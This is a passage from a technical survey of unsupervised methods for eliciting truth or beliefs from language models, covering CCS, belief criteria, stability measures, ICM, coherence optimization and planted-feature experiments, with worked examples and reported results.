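which treats 0 and 1 alike. The theorem says that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same loss. To construct it, keep the probabilities wherever the original probe already gives the desired answer, and subtract both from one everywhere else. For a question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the change looks like this:

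| | p⁺ | p⁻ | p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 | Smallest distance from 0 or 1 | Estimate for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Changed | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The sum's difference from one changes sign, but squaring removes the sign. The four numbers in the confidence loss only change places. The loss is therefore 0.02 in both rows, but the estimate goes from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same argument works for any two probabilities unless the estimate is exactly 0.5. So for n questions, all 2ⁿ possible sets of answers can have the same loss.

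Going back to the original loss would not avoid this conclusion, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer and leaves that loss unchanged.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe might not be able to express them, and that training might not find them.

The city example shows why linearity matters. A probe that only detects whether the text mentions a city gives both answers to a question the same probability, so its loss is high. To reach zero loss, the probe must give a high probability to "Yes" after a question about a city and to "No" after any other question. A linear probe can't do this if the activation stores the subject and the answer in separate entries, because it needs an entry that already combines them. For the same reason, a linear probe couldn't separate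 true from false statements before normalisation in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network.

Truth is also such a combination, since an answer is true if it matches the correct one. Computing that match is useful to a model, but computing whether "Yes" coincides with the mention of a city has no obvious use. The theorems therefore cover far more features than a model is likely to represent, whereas Burns and colleagues' claim was about features that a model does represent.

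However, a linear probe can often fit almost any set of answers to its training questions. Suppose there are 300 questions, and so 600 texts, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Unless the activations have linear relationships beyond those caused by subtracting the averages, some linear probe can get arbitrarily close to zero loss for any set of answers that includes both a "Yes" and a "No", which is all but two of the 2³⁰⁰ possible sets. Such a probe would have memorised its answers, so we would learn little from it about new questions. Roger's finding that CCS probes often violate negation consistency outside the training set suggests that some of this happens in practice.

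When many probes fit equally well, which one training finds depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call inductive biases, which can come from the prompt, the training algorithm or the model. One bias favours large differences between activations. To give an answer a probability of 0.95, a linear probe needs a score of about 3. If the answer's activation has a projection of 3 onto some direction, a θ of length 1 is enough, but if the projection is 0.03, θ needs a length of 100. Burns and colleagues started each search with a θ of length 1 and adjusted it gradually, so the search can reach a low loss much sooner in a direction along which activations differ widely.

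This bias may well lead to truth if truth is salient. But then the argument for the method depends on how models happen to represent truth, rather than on a property that only truth has. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues, which suggests that a learner without supervision can't identify the separate factors behind its data, such as an object's shape and position.

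### What more logic buys

CCS uses only the rule for negation. Consider three statements:

- A: Madrid is in Spain.
- B: Seven is odd.
- C: Madrid is in Spain and seven is odd.

If a search treats them as unrelated, each can be true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them, all with zero loss. But C is the conjunction of A and B, so it must be true when both are true and false otherwise. This leaves four:

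| A | B | C | All labels reversed | Is the reversed version consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False, False, False | Yes |
| True | False | False | False, True, True | No |
| False | True | False | True, False, True | No |
| False | False | False | True, True, True | Yes |

The saving grows with the number of compound statements. Ten unrelated statements and the 45 conjunctions of two of them make 55 statements, and negation consistency alone allows 2⁵⁵ ways to label them. The rule for "and" reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because the labels of the ten simple statements determine the rest. Choosing among these takes ten bits, one for each simple statement. Further use of "and", "or" and "not" can't reduce the number, because every way of labelling unrelated statements is logically possible.

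Rules about meaning can help when statements are related. If Madrid is in Spain, it is not in Peru, so a search could reject any labelling that puts it in both. But someone has to supply such rules, and people with very different opinions about the world accept most of them.

### Finding the "true" end with conjunctions

The same table shows how logic can fix the sign of a direction, which the CCS loss does not determine. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose taking two statements that a probe has put in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false and their disjunction (the two joined by "or") must be true. The group where the probe puts the conjunction is therefore the false one.

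In the table, this works in the second and third rows, where A and B differ, because reversing every label would make C true although one of its parts is false. It doesn't work in the first and fourth rows, where A, B and C are all in the same group. Reversing the labels there gives another consistent set, so the group could be either the true one or the false one.

Researchers can always find a suitable pair, because a statement and its negation belong to different groups. Joining the two with "and" gives a sentence that is false whatever the facts are, such as "Madrid is in Spain and Madrid is not in Spain." Researchers therefore know one label from logic alone, and that is enough to tell which group is true and which is false.

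The proposal assumes that the model evaluates conjunctions and that the direction represents the result. If the direction only added up the truth of the parts, a conjunction of one true and one false statement would score halfway between the groups. Such a direction could explain some of the successful transfer to "and" and "or". If the model treated "and" like "or", the method would make the wrong choice, because reversing every label turns the rule for one into the rule for the other. Burns and colleagues describe the method only as possible in principle.

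### Why a consistent simulated person passes every test

Suppose someone believes Madrid is in Portugal but is right about arithmetic. This person labels A false, B true and C false, as in the third row of the table. The correct labels are in the first row. Both rows obey the rules for negation and conjunction, so those rules cannot be used to tell which row is correct.

The same holds for every rule of logic or probability, because a consistent person's beliefs satisfy them all by definition. If a model represents what this person would say about each statement, that feature will pass any test that truth passes only because truth is consistent. To exclude that feature, a test would need other information, such as a fact about Madrid or about how the model uses the two features.

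Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect stricter consistency checks to remove arbitrary features but not simulated believers. They offer this as a conjecture about future methods, not a third theorem. The logical part of the argument is certain, but the conclusion also depends on whether models represent such believers, and how consistently. Strict checks could exclude simulations that are less consistent than the model's own beliefs, as a commenter on Burns's essay suggested.

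Checks with "and" can also exclude some group opinions. Suppose three people hold the views in the first three rows of the table. Two accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts C. The majority view is then true, true, false, which breaks the rule for "and". A feature that represents the majority view could therefore fail these checks on questions that divide people, even though each person's views are consistent.

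### How many believers a model represents

Burns's plan to list a model's truth-like features and choose among them depends on the model having few such features besides those that represent the opinions of people mentioned in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because models can represent large numbers of features and, they argue, a model predicts internet text better if it represents the views of different political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions.

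Both views allow a model to represent Alice's opinion after reading about Alice, so finding a named character's opinion does not settle the dispute. The dispute is about how many opinions the model represents when the text does not indicate whose they are.

Researchers could test this with statements on which, say, fifty kinds of believer are known to disagree. They would show the model the statements without naming any believer, and train a labelled probe for each one. Most believers are right about most things, so a probe could score well by detecting only whether a statement is true. Each probe should therefore be scored only on statements where its believer departs from both the truth and common opinion, drawn from subjects left out of training. The researchers would then remove the direction each probe found and check whether the model became worse at predicting what that kind of believer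 writes. Farquhar and colleagues would be right if most of the fifty passed, and Burns would be right if only two or three did.

Existing results don't indicate how many views a model would acquire from ordinary text. The quirky models and one of Joshi and colleagues' networks seemed to represent the view of an absent speaker, but their training included only a few speakers with simple patterns of error.

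### Four criteria for a belief

If consistency can't identify a belief, other conditions have to contribute. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | A rival that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that a probe reads are mostly true where the model should know the answer | What scientists accept |
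| Coherence | They obey logic and probability, and rewording does not change them | What is true in a consistent fictional world |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading them works across subjects | What an educated person would say |
| Use | The model relies on them to produce its output in the way one relies on beliefs | The view of the character whose words the model is predicting |

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their requirements, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs would help to explain why language models perform so well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. The requirement applies only to obvious questions. A model can still have false beliefs about economics, and a probe that works on obvious questions might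 reveal them.

But on questions with settled answers, truth coincides with many other properties. For example, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe for accuracy alone, and negating statements of common facts lowered its accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even in versions trained on some other negated statements. Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but it is harder to find statements that separate truth from what is widely accepted.

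Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence also covers equivalences that don't follow from logic alone, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same probability. Finally, it requires a probe that works on two statements to work on their conjunction.

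Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence alone is too weak because too many other structures satisfy it. Their strongest example is truth in some other possible world, which can differ from ours in any number of facts and still be perfectly coherent. Each row of the table above describes such a world. Two of their other examples are weaker because they can break the coherence rules. One is being true and easy to verify. Nobody can easily verify whether the number of stars is even or odd, so neither statement has this property and negation consistency fails. The other is what most Westerners believe, which can violate the rule for "and".

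Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If the same decoding works for cities, numbers and medicine, researchers have some reason to trust it on a subject where they have no labels. A direction that pointed the opposite way for one subject would count as a different decoding, even if it lay along the same line. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for more complicated schemes. If models represented the truth of simple statements in early layers and that of compound statements in later ones, a method that read each kind from the right layers could still be uniform.

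### What use adds

A feature meets the criterion of use if the model relies on it when answering. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a person going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends the newspaper instead, this is evidence that the model was relying on the feature. The arbitrary features in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems should fail this test, because changing them would have no systematic effect on how well the model answers.

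It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation when the representation is of a belief than when it is of grammar. If researchers change a feature for "people" from plural to singular, the model should replace "are" with "is". But a belief's effect on behaviour also depends on the model's aims. A model that tries to inform and one that tries to deceive both benefit from knowing the truth, but they give opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a general decline in performance rather than a specific change in output.

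Even then, showing that a feature affects the output isn't enough, because a model also has to use its representation of a mistaken person's opinion to predict what that person will write. The tests need tasks in which the facts matter and the speaker's opinion doesn't. In the SmartVault example, what the camera will show depends on how the thief tampers with it, whatever an onlooker would conclude. A feature probably tracks the state of the vault if changing it makes the predicted video worse, and probably tracks the onlooker's opinion if changing it affects only what the model expects the onlooker to write. This pattern of effects could distinguish the two features, which coherence can't do.

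### How well a belief survives other claims

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should behave over time, but suggest that some should remain stable as the model receives new information during a conversation. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure something similar, namely how well support for a belief survives when one assumes other claims the model does not reject. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

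The measure adapts a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Let P be a statement the model believes, and let X be all the other statements that it either believes or is undecided about. Let t be the threshold for belief. In Leitgeb's sense, P is stable if its probability stays above t whichever statement in X one assumes. Dies and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing condition with a share:

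γ(P) = (number of statements x in X with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P assuming x. If the threshold is 0.4 and the probability of P is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 under four assumptions, γ is 3/4.

To estimate these quantities, the team used the labelled probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed to separate "true", "false" and "neither". They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classified as true. For Pr(P | x), they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained another probe on them. They labelled each sentence the same as P if x was "true" or "neither", and "neither" if x was "false".

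The experiments tested 12 chat models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. The average γ for a typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for treatments and 0.74 for word meanings. In a typical model, the probability of a belief alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability. Part of the remaining variation was systematic, since the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models.

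For their main test of behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched pairs of beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and measured the average change in the probability of its first answer. The less stable belief changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of about one to three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The 36 results are also not independent, because all the models judged statements from the same three datasets. Less stable beliefs probably do change more when challenged, but the association is weak.

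It is less clear what the measure captures. Most pairs of statements concern unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities, so assuming one should hardly change the probability a rational believer gives the other. A low γ may therefore often mean that an extra clause disturbs the model or the probe, not that the model has a reason to doubt P. The absolute values also depend on the method. When the team derived Pr(P | x) from a probe on "x and P", the ranking of beliefs was similar but most values were close to 1.

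Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of P, x and "Given x, P" were compatible with one another. At most 0.21% of the combinations were exactly compatible, though the probabilities typically needed to change by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points to become compatible. A search that required perfect consistency would therefore reject almost all of these probes' readings. If it tolerated errors of this size, it would also accept a simulated person whose views were only roughly consistent.

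Stability can't exclude such a person either. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement resistant to all evidence would be highly stable without being reliable. If a model simulates a dogmatic character, the character's opinions could have a higher γ than the model's own beliefs.

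## Using the coherence of a model's answers in place of its activations

CCS looks for a consistent pattern in a model's activations, but researchers can also look for one in its answers. They search for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best, using the model's own probabilities to measure the fit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method of this kind that Burns helped develop. ICM labels a whole dataset and then trains the model on those labels, so it produces a retrained model instead of a direction.

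### How the method scores a set of labels

ICM starts with a pretrained model, meaning one trained only to predict text, and a list of unlabelled claims. Each claim appears in a prompt that ends "I think this Claim is", so that the next word should be "True" or "False". To score one label, ICM shows the model all the other claims with their current labels and records the probability of the label in question. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labelled set D:

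P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is high if the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples. Truth is one such rule, but so is calling everything true. If every claim in a prompt has the label "True", a language model will tend to predict "True" for the next claim whatever its content. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, I(D):

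U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The setting α determines how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Labels contradict each other if "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" get the same label, or if two different answers to the same question are both labeled true.

Consider four claims about which city is further north:

1. Madrid is north of Seville.
2. Seville is north of Madrid.
3. Oslo is north of Rome.
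4. Rome is north of Oslo.

The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column uses α = 1 and natural logarithms, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
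| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

"All true" has the highest mutual predictability and loses only because of its contradictions. Four of the 16 possible labellings contain no contradiction, and mutual predictability determines which of them is chosen. It favours the correct labels over the fully reversed ones because the model already associates the word "True" with true claims. CCS cannot make this distinction because its loss is the same for both ends of a direction.

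The penalty for contradictions is not always enough. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which in this example would give "all true" a higher score (−14.3) than the correct labels (−21.1). They found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

The rule for questions is also cruder than the rule for comparisons. As stated, it forbids labelling every answer true but allows labelling every answer false. It is also too strict for questions with many correct answers, such as one in TruthfulQA about which cities get less rain than Boston.

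### How the search works

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM instead gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a claim, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to claims with labels.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the others. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for that pair and keep the combination with the highest score.
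3. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T).

T, called the temperature, falls as the search proceeds. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from poor labellings. In a test on 128 claims, ICM needed about two to four steps per claim.

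When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the errors. But starting with random labels for every claim, instead of only some, often trapped the search in a poor solution.

### Results against human and reference labels

The main tests used pretrained Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The model judges solutions to school mathematics problems in GSM8K verification and answers to questions about misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In the Alpaca task, named after a dataset that shares its name with the model discussed earlier, it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote.

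Wen and colleagues trained the models on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy, in percent, on new examples:

| Task | ICM's labels | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not tested |

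Each label in the Alpaca dataset comes from one person, while the test measures agreement with the majority of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority's preference better than training on individual opinions did, but this doesn't show that it found the truth. The comparison with CCS also doesn't isolate the benefit of the new scoring function, because ICM retrains the whole model and CCS only finds a direction in its activations.

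The same Llama models were about 48% accurate on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca when prompted without examples. Wen and colleagues were at first sceptical of such a large improvement, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with all labels removed. One member of the team also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

The errors that remain in ICM's labels are not random. Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and prompting the model with them worked substantially less well than prompting it with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, the labels reveal something about what the model takes to be correct, including where it is wrong.

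The gender task shows that ICM can recover information that people lack, since human judges were only 60% accurate on the test pairs. The 2022 experiments with CCS recovered no such information. But the prompt named the property to look for, and human opinion was too inaccurate to be a strong alternative to the correct labels. The result does not show what ICM would find where people confidently share a mistaken view.

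### Assistants trained without human labels

The developers also used ICM to train chat assistants. They first trained a reward model, which scores replies, on labels from ICM, and then trained an assistant to produce replies with high scores. For comparison, they trained another assistant in the same way with a reward model based on human labels. Anthropic's post on the method, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, and the current version of the paper report this experiment with different models:

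| | Anthropic's post | Current paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Judge of the replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model | Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| Result for the assistant without human labels | Preferred to the other assistant | Equal on average, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code |

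In both versions, another model scored the quality of the assistant's replies, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the replies were true.

The paper also tests the reward models on their own. With 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM's labels were slightly better than human ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method can only bring out abilities a model already has, and that good human labels can add to those. They still expect ICM to do better than human labels on tasks where future models far exceed human ability.

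### The concept must already be salient

The main limit Wen and colleagues state is that ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model. To demonstrate this, they built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since the model does not normally judge a poem to be better for mentioning the sun.

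This is an extreme case, because no method could have identified the preference without labels. The outcome is harder to predict when the prompt names the right concept but another is more prominent. The methods Canavan and colleagues tested often went wrong in that situation. Because ICM favors any rule that makes the labels predictable from one another, labeling medical claims by what a doctor would say could score almost the same as labeling them by what is true.

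The second limit listed in the post is that ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, so it does not work with long texts. The paper describes a variant that splits the dataset into parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. People still have to describe the task and check that the model has interpreted it as they intended.

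### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why ICM and similar methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which the chain rule breaks into steps:

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Each answer is conditional only on those before it, and the best answers to separate questions need not form the most coherent set. In one example, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, by 35% to 30% in each case. But people who choose mayonnaise for one always choose it for the other, so the joint probability of mayonnaise on both is 0.3. The joint probability of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is only 0.175.

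ICM's mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, including later ones. In a long list, this usually gives nearly the same result as conditioning each answer only on earlier ones. The 900th of 1,000 answers is conditioned on 999 others instead of 899, but 899 are probably more than enough for the model to pick up the pattern. The two measures differ mainly in the first few terms, which reflect how plausible the pattern was to begin with when only earlier answers are used.

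An invented example shows that those terms can matter. Suppose two questions each have a standard answer, a crank's answer and a third answer. The model gives a probability of 0.80 to both standard answers together, 0.08 to each of the two pairs that combine a standard answer with a third answer, 0.03 to both third answers together and 0.01 to both of the crank's answers together. It gives zero probability to any pair that includes only one of the crank's answers.

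| Pair of answers | Joint probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.80 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Both the crank's | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 |

Mutual predictability gives the crank's answers a high score because each makes the other certain, while coherence gives them a low score because the model assigns a low probability to the whole view. ICM's gradual search might never reach such a set of answers, but its score does not penalise one. Qiu and colleagues note a similar debate in philosophy about whether beliefs that support one another are circular.

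To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly choose a question and draw a new answer to it, conditional on the current answers to the others. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. Under mild conditions, it eventually visits each set of answers in proportion to the set's joint probability, or to a power of that probability that favours coherent sets more strongly. Qiu and colleagues also show that a debate between two copies of a model is a version of this procedure in which the two questions are why a claim is right and why it is wrong.

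The definition assumes that the order of the questions does not affect the joint probability. This assumption holds for ideal Bayesian reasoning but only approximately for language models, whose predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the resulting error.

### What the theory proves

The main theorem concerns a procedure that is given labelled examples, unlabelled questions and a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of answers. The procedure chooses the set that maximizes accuracy on the examples minus a penalty for being improbable under the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the chosen set and show that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because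 it has learned from the largest sample of data.

The bound holds except with some small probability δ, and its main deduction from accuracy is

√(2 log₂(1/δ) / N)

The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe a typical set of answers. If a set takes 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be about 1,000. The deduction would then be 14 percentage points with 100,000 labelled examples, but more than 100 points with 1,000 examples, which would leave no guarantee.

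Qiu and colleagues caution that a method that maximises a lower bound need not be the most accurate in practice, especially if the bound is loose, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties experimentally. The theorem also doesn't cover ICM directly, because ICM has no term for accuracy on labelled examples. They conjecture that a pretrained model makes this term unnecessary, since its predictions already reflect the data it learned from, but they give only a heuristic argument for this.

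The theorem measures accuracy by agreement with answers from the distribution that generates the data, so even a tight bound would not guarantee true answers. If that distribution describes what people write, a misconception that most of them share usually counts as accurate.

Qiu and colleagues answer the objection that coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory by arguing that such theories contradict most of a model's training data and so start with low coherence. This is a good reply for fringe views, but not for errors that are common in the data. They also say the approach can fail when the true set of answers is less coherent under the prior than a typical set.

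Their experiments, which they call preliminary, give only limited support to coherence. On mathematics problems, 40 rounds of sampling raised the average accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 24.9% to 35.6%. But the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so accuracy often declined later in sampling. Part of the gap between 35.6% and 45.9% comes from choosing the best round after the fact.

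In another experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters evaluated GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems, some of which were deliberately wrong but convincing. When the small model read the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems raised each other's probability. It is unclear whether this measure would work for unintentional errors.

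A third experiment shows that selecting for coherence can favor a common persona instead of truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis read like spiritual advice. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which the effect was especially clear. Still, adopting a common persona made the answers more coherent, and a persona can have mistaken beliefs as well as a style.

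### Agreement across related facts

Other researchers use coherence to judge single answers. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the prompt included misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Giving the same answer every time is therefore weak evidence that a model holds that answer firmly.

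Their alternative, neighbour-consistency belief (NCB), also tests related facts, such as other events in the same person's career:

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 0.71.

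Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time, with about eight related facts each. They tested four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, using only facts that each model had always answered correctly, and compared the 35% with the highest NCB to the 35% with the lowest. These are the losses in accuracy, in percent, when other speakers in the prompt interfered:

| Model | Highest NCB | Lowest NCB |
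|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Misleading documents had a similar effect. The difference between the groups persisted across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It was less reliable in the most extreme 5%, which contained only about 30 facts per group, and in one comparison it reversed. Overall, a model is harder to mislead about a fact if it also answers questions about the surrounding facts correctly.

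Training can also produce this stability. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had not known and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Accuracy under interference averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary method. They warn that someone could use the same training to entrench false information.

### Agreement across contexts

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, change the context instead of the question. They put a sentence on the same topic before the question, chosen so that it gives no hint about the answer. Before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They took 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and computed cross-contextual consistency (C3):

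C3 = 1 − D

where D is the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. No step requires the correct answer.

They then checked how well C3 separated correct from incorrect answers. Self-consistency, the main rival, measures how often a model repeats its answer to an unchanged question. The AUROCs, averaged over 16 models, were:

| Task | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
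| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Facts in long texts | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 was better on every task, though mostly by a small margin, and on statistics it was not far above chance. The models' self-reported confidence was close to 0.5 throughout. In the Llama and Mistral families, C3 was generally more informative for larger models.

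C3 measures how much a model's answers change between the two conditions, not how varied they are. A model that guesses in the same proportions in both therefore has a distance of 0 and a perfect score, even though it has no settled answer.

### Why consistent errors pass

Suppose a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It gives this answer 30 times out of 30, with or without a neutral remark about capitals, so its C3 is 1. Wu and colleagues state that a model can be consistent and still wrong. They found many questions with stable answers but low accuracy, particularly in statistics, and attribute this pattern to misconceptions that several models share.

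NCB as Xu and colleagues define it would give the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital a score of 0, but only because it compares each answer with the correct one. Where nobody knows the correct answers, researchers could measure only whether the model's answers agree with one another. The model might also say that the Australian parliament is in Sydney and that Canberra is not the seat of government. These answers support each other as well as the true ones would, so this version of the test would miss the error.

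*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same question from errors that vary. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the repeated ones, or more. All four types of error detector in the study had serious difficulty with the repeated errors.

Different models often repeat different errors, so the study added the activations of a second model to the detector. This improved detection considerably in three families of models. A second model should help less with the misconceptions that Wu and colleagues describe, since one that has learned the same mistake from similar text can't reveal it.

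## Experiments that plant a rival feature

Researchers can test whether an unlabelled search finds truth rather than another feature by planting a second feature in the data and checking which one the search finds. The planted feature has to be independent of the correct answers. Suppose a character in the text calls each film review positive or negative at random. The character's remark matches the review's sentiment half of the time, so a search that follows the remark perfectly is 50% accurate on the sentiment.

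Burns and colleagues took the success of very simple methods as evidence that truth is salient in a model's activations. Planting a rival feature shows what these methods return when something is more salient than truth. Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that any set of answers can have a perfect CCS loss, also ran five experiments in 2023 to see what these methods find in practice.

### Random words and a stated opinion

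The team used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (also used by Burns and colleagues), and T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B with extra training to follow instructions). The data were film reviews from IMDb, yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, and short texts from DBpedia to sort by topic. On each dataset, the team compared CCS with the top principal component of the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts those differences into two groups of nearby points. They used random directions as a lower baseline and a probe trained with labels as an upper one.

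They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. This matters because CCS runs that differ only in their starting point can find different features.

In the first experiment, the team added "Banana" to the end of half the texts and "Shed" to the end of the rest, using the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. With Chinchilla and the film reviews, all the unlabelled methods classified sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy dropped to 50% with them. The principal component and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS runs fell into two groups, and a substantial number separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

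The result varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla, so the principal component and k-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found the planted words. The words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models. With T5-11B, the unsupervised methods were near chance on DBpedia, although a labelled probe could solve the task, so the information was present but not salient enough for them to find.

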